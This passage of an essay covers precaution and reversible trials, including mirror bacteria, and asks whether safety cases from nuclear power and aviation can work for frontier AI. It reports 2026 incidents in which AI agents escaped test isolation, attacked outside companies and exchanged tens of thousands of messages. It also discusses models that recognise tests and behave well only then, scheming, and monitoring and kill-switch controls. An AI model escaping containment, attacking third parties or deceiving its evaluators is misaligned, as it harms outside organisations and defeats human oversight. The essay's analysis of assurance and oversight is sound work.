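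Defenders of caution can reply that a delay usually withholds benefits only while it lasts, whereas ruin ends all future benefits. This is often a good reason to wait when the danger is global, but it is weaker if a temporary ban is likely to become permanent or if the delayed technology would protect people against another catastrophe.

### Steps that people can retrace

Supporters of these rules would disagree about modified crops or how much to spend on the climate. But each rule gives them reasons to prefer small, reversible steps, as long as the steps are informative and the harm stays small.

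Suppose the team in the worked example could first try the project at a hundredth of its full size. The trial would delay the full project at a cost of 2 and would reveal a flaw nine times in ten. If the harm shrank with the size of the trial, a flaw would cost 8 during the trial instead of 800. Ignoring any small gain from the trial itself, this plan is worth:

7.9 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 8 ≈ 7

That is much better than the 2 from going straight to full size. But if the flaw released something that could spread by itself, even the small trial could cause the full loss of 800. The plan would then be worth about zero, because the team would have accepted the delay and gained no protection. Staged deployment works for self-driving cars because one car's crash does not make the others crash.

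Containment barriers can keep a failure in a small trial from spreading. Taleb and colleagues recommend them so that people can learn from local mistakes. The barriers have to be very reliable if many groups do the same work, because even a small chance of a leak adds up over many trials.

Where containment might fail, people need good evidence of safety before they take an irreversible step. American environmental law requires a weaker version of this for major federal projects. Agencies must describe any irreversible commitment of resources, and courts have insisted that they consider the environmental effects before making it. Agencies do not have to prove that the project is safe.

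Some scientists have asked for a stricter test for "mirror" organisms. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 scientists thought it was probably at least a decade away.

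In December 2024, 38 scientists advised in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria unless there was compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the scientists had worked towards making mirror cells. The group warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and other predators that normally control bacteria might be unable to attack them. The bacteria could then spread widely and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists did not think built-in safeguards, such as making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, were sufficient reason to proceed.

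The warning about mirror bacteria rests on inference, since none exists to test. Such a bacterium might grow poorly in nature because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it to use. But some nutrients have no left-handed or right-handed form, and ordinary bacteria can grow on some of these, so a shortage of usable nutrients cannot be relied on to stop it.

The case for waiting is unusually strong for mirror bacteria. A released bacterium could multiply, so keeping a trial outside the laboratory small would not necessarily limit the harm. Scientists can learn more without creating one, for example by testing how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. But the decisive test might require the organism itself, as with Hawking radiation and the collider, so the evidence the scientists ask for may never be complete. Waiting for it would still mean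 giving up fairly little, because chemists can already make some mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without a living mirror cell.

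## Do assurance methods from nuclear power and aviation work for frontier AI?

AI seems well suited to small, reversible trials because a developer can usually shut a model down, whereas nobody could recall a mirror bacterium that had escaped. However, a trial that should stay inside one company can still harm another. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in its own research systems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

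AI developers have been borrowing assurance methods from nuclear power and aviation since 2024. Rules about who can stop the work, and when, transfer fairly well, but methods that depend on failure statistics transfer badly because AI models change too fast and may behave differently during tests.

### The first AI safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do this. Joshua Clymer and colleagues published a similar framework that year. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) outlined safety arguments for future, more capable models. Anthropic said the sketches were not full safety cases, which could run to hundreds of pages and would ideally end with an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe.

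The idea of safety cases for AI spread quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic, and its staff sketched several, including an argument that a model was incapable of serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mentioned safety cases in their safety policies.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York reviewed this work in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) and concluded that it had taken the name and the basic idea from older industries but far too little of the method. Their main objection is that the AI proposals concentrate on the decision to deploy, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. Engineers in the older industries begin a safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system is scrapped. Aircraft makers, for example, base their argument on decisions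 made throughout a plane's design, rather than on the fact that it didn't crash during testing. For an AI model, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data, and whether to adopt a design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder to read.

Hazard analysis was also thin. Clymer and colleagues considered only catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask what happens when developers have given a model the wrong goal. A conventional analysis would list the wrong goal as a hazard from the start and then estimate how bad the results could be, rather than count it only once the damage reaches billions. Definitions of catastrophe can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's older safety policy may define catastrophic risk differently.

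The York researchers also want developers to record the residual risk after each safeguard and name the person who accepts it. In their example, a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

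The critique is persuasive as a list of omissions but weaker as evidence that the full method would work. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a diagram covering two hazards, weapons knowledge and a model that deceptively appears to share its developers' aims. The diagram draws on published research instead of the records of a real model, so it shows how to organise the evidence but not whether doing so would catch a dangerous model. Habli also co-wrote the earlier review that judged the evidence for safety cases to be weak even in the industries that have long used them.

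The problem extends beyond safety cases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that new AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it, while existing AI standards predate the most capable general-purpose models.

### Why the statistics do not carry over

A safety engineer assessing a new pump can look up how often similar motors fail, but AI has no settled design with a comparable failure record. Feakins and colleagues count the lack of industry standards among the greatest obstacles to AI safety cases, because engineers normally derive detailed safety requirements from such standards. AI developers have defined levels of dangerous capability that resemble the safety integrity levels used for industrial equipment, but each company decides where its levels begin and what they require.

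Frontier AI models also change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November, while a British nuclear plant usually goes ten years between periodic reviews. The count of failure-free use restarts with each new model, on the strictest reading of the statistics.

A popular model might handle enough conversations in those ten weeks to satisfy the 3/n rule for quite a low failure rate. But ordinary conversations are poor evidence of how an agent with powerful tools will behave when it finds a gap in its containment. Running many copies doesn't provide independent evidence, because copies of one model share its faults. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the July evaluation joined the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst who treated them as 1,200 independent trials would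 have badly misjudged the risk.

Expert judgement cannot easily fill the gap, since even the seven-part AI safety argument described earlier needed about 99.3% confidence in every part.

Developers discover some capabilities only after they have begun using a model internally. OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires extra safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, so OpenAI has to detect that level while still developing the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools only after this determination, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The requirement had previously covered only certain kinds of training and evaluation.

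The most unusual difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. An aircraft's wing bends by the same amount whether or not an inspector is watching. Suppose a developer considers three possibilities for a new model:

- **90%:** it is safe.
- **5%:** it does something dangerous in one task in 100.
- **5%:** it does so just as often in real use, but recognises every test and behaves well.

After 1,000 clean tests, the developer can practically rule out the second possibility. The third predicts clean tests just as well as the first, so its probability hardly changes, and confidence in the model's safety stops at:

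0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 95%

Even after a million more tests of the same kind, the chance of a dangerous act on the next real task would still be about one in 1,900.

The same doubt applies to an encouraging result cited by Feakins and colleagues. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, used new training to reduce the risk of "scheming", or covertly working against a developer's aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If the training also made models better at recognising tests, the true reduction would be smaller. Developers need evidence that does not depend on the model mistaking a test for deployment, such as monitoring of its real work or analysis of its internal activity.

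### The assumptions that failed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had reached systems outside the test environment.

| Event | Assumption that failed | How it came to light | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 11–13 July | The test environment kept them off the internet | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and a two-week pause in some training |
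| Anthropic's models breached three organisations in tests going back to April | The tests were set up to keep the models away from real organisations | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| An OpenAI model in training reached the internet, 20 September | The strengthened isolation would hold | A monitoring model detected it | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days and disconnected them from the internet |

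CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how the agents in the July attack exploited weaknesses in their shared research infrastructure. METR found that the supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were therefore isolated neither from the internet nor from one another. A safety argument that treated these two kinds of isolation as independent barriers would have been wrong in the same way as the argument for the airliner's three flight computers.

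Hugging Face also knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and later acknowledged that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Monitoring commonly fails this way, because people leave work unmonitored when they underestimate its risk.

Anthropic's case, reported by Anadolu Agency, involved a simpler assumption about how its tests were configured. The first misconfigured tests took place in April, about three months before the public disclosure. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

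The September incident at OpenAI is the most informative, because the company had just strengthened the barrier that failed. A configuration error gave the model limited internet access, which it used to contact an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this time the monitor noticed. Defence in depth worked as designed, since a second barrier caught the escape after the first had failed again, but a single detection cannot show how many escapes the monitor would miss. OpenAI linked the pause that followed to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

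### How OpenAI now judges its own models

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets an internal advisory group recommend safeguards. The company's leaders can reject these recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. On 28 September 2026 the company proposed a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

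Several of the proposals address the problems above. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They would also keep unalterable records of agents' actions and hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the software that grades the model, so that training does not teach it to disguise its reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

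Under OpenAI's proposed safety principles for frontier AI training, several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. There was no comparable default after the first 737 MAX crash.

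Like other safety barriers, extra vetoes add little protection if they can all fail for the same reason, such as reviewers trusting the same flawed document. The reviewers also all work for the company that wants the model, which makes Leveson's warning about confirmation bias especially relevant. OpenAI would judge managers partly on their safety cases and how they handle incidents, which gives them a reason to take the work seriously. But fear of blame can also discourage people from reporting problems, as Sagan found in the American military.

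By November some of this was in operation. OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job involving AI agents must have an approved safety case, and that if Control Room fails, the models it controls stop. The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring model decides to intervene. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor figures on how often it has stopped a job.

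OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes different safeguards for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company relies heavily on containment. When staff begin using a model, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and code, so the company relies more on behavioural tests and close monitoring. At public release, the company adds safeguards against large-scale misuse. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI concluded from the July attack that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI's staged approach is close to the staged permissions for Sizewell B, except that OpenAI grants its own permissions.

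The company has also delayed its own work. In August it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, restarting it on 28 August. It then stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

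OpenAI wants competitors to accept similar constraints. On 30 November it proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model that became far more capable by reasoning for longer could therefore remain below a threshold defined by perplexity alone. Outsiders also cannot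 verify the figures OpenAI has published.

### Outside assessors

Independent assessors could test OpenAI's judgements, and in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give them the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims that resemble a small safety case: that training did not reward the model for subverting its safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that the model has not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

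The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the limits of OpenAI's arrangement with four assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI cannot have a finding removed merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo, one of the assessors, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

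Three safety researchers said these terms would make it easy to hide problems and fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently dismissed the three, reportedly over how they shared information with an outside safety group. OpenAI says the terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality. Some limits are reasonable, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The limits would be easier to accept if at least one assessor could check whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

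### Anthropic's ratings and its delay

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on periodic risk reports, in which the company publishes its own assessment of the dangers.

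Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "very low" for one model and "low" for a later one. Publishing the worse rating shows that the company was willing to revise its conclusion. But the change could also be an early stage of the normalisation of deviance, if each new rating seems acceptable because it is only slightly worse than the last. An outsider could distinguish the two more easily if Anthropic had stated in advance which rating would stop a release and what evidence would lead to that rating. "Low" also has no fixed numerical meaning, so the ratings don't show whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

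In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft. In the passage, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he added that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic acted before a failure forced it to, which is what a precautionary rule should achieve.

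Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can tell when the work is good enough to proceed. It accepts that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had already disclosed one in a share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. It makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's new rule against using a frontier model to develop more capable ones for 14 days after training it, since safety research is exempt and the company decides what qualifies.

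The delay is compatible with the dropped pledge because Anthropic can still pause but is no longer bound to do so when a rival is close behind. The equivalent in aviation would be maintenance rules that stopped binding an airline whenever a competitor cut its fares.

### The dispute over safety culture

In autumn 2026 David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major releases. In an essay quoted at length on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, he argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years he had never knowingly met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

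Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the core of this criticism was "substantial and correct", and that practices good enough for the models of 2025 would no longer prevent serious incidents. His reply carries weight because he had an obvious reason to defend the company. It also supports the York researchers' view that good organisation matters more as models become more capable and harder to understand. Feakins and colleagues criticise earlier work for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable models.

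Robinson's evidence is one person's experience, and a company could hire nuclear engineers without giving them any power. Plenty of experienced aviation companies worked on the Nimrod's safety case. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written before Robinson resigned, gives OpenAI's official position that it will slow or stop work it cannot make safe and has done so before. Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, also acknowledged that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and called for mandatory national regulation.

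Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans. Mowshowitz thinks the company works harder on its safety culture than its rivals, but says some of its staff expect to manage somehow because they think they are better at running things. He bases this on private conversations, which outsiders cannot check.

### Provisional assurance or premature approval?

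OpenAI's supporters can argue that it is doing what provisional assurance requires. It has changed its safeguards, stopped training and withheld a model as evidence arrived. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, made a version of this argument for "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in steps and learning from their use. He wrote that if the models are now too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment.

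Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, now regrets helping to spread the idea. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws because that speeds up releases but not learning. The same distinction applies to the July attack. OpenAI could have found the weaknesses in its isolation without harm to Hugging Face by attacking its own systems under stricter containment, as it now does.

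The order of events also supports the view that approval is coming before the evidence. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after finding that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. Only on 28 September did it publish its guidelines on the documents needed to continue such a run. OpenAI did have some safeguards, since it had used the hold to conduct smaller tests and the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. But outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence met a standard OpenAI had set beforehand.

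Others see these incidents as ordinary engineering failures with known remedies. Misconfigured tests, shared infrastructure and gaps in monitoring are familiar from older industries. Amodei (2026) argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and he believes the right choices can make those risks very small. Mowshowitz calls this an "operational excellence" theory in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts they would be enough for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

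A hypothetical calculation shows why the two positions may diverge. Suppose a model tries to escape its test environment in one run in 1,000, and isolation fails in one of every 100 attempts. An escape would then occur once in 100,000 runs. If better engineering made isolation ten times more reliable but the next model tried to escape ten times as often, the escape rate would not change. It would rise if that model were also better at finding weaknesses. Engineers know how to improve isolation, but they do not yet know how to ensure that a more capable model will not try to escape. Robinson himself calls this part of the problem a matter of science rather than engineering.

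The practical disagreement is over how long that science will take. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development. Lifland thinks this would probably also require an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He could make that promise easier to check by stating now what evidence would change his mind.
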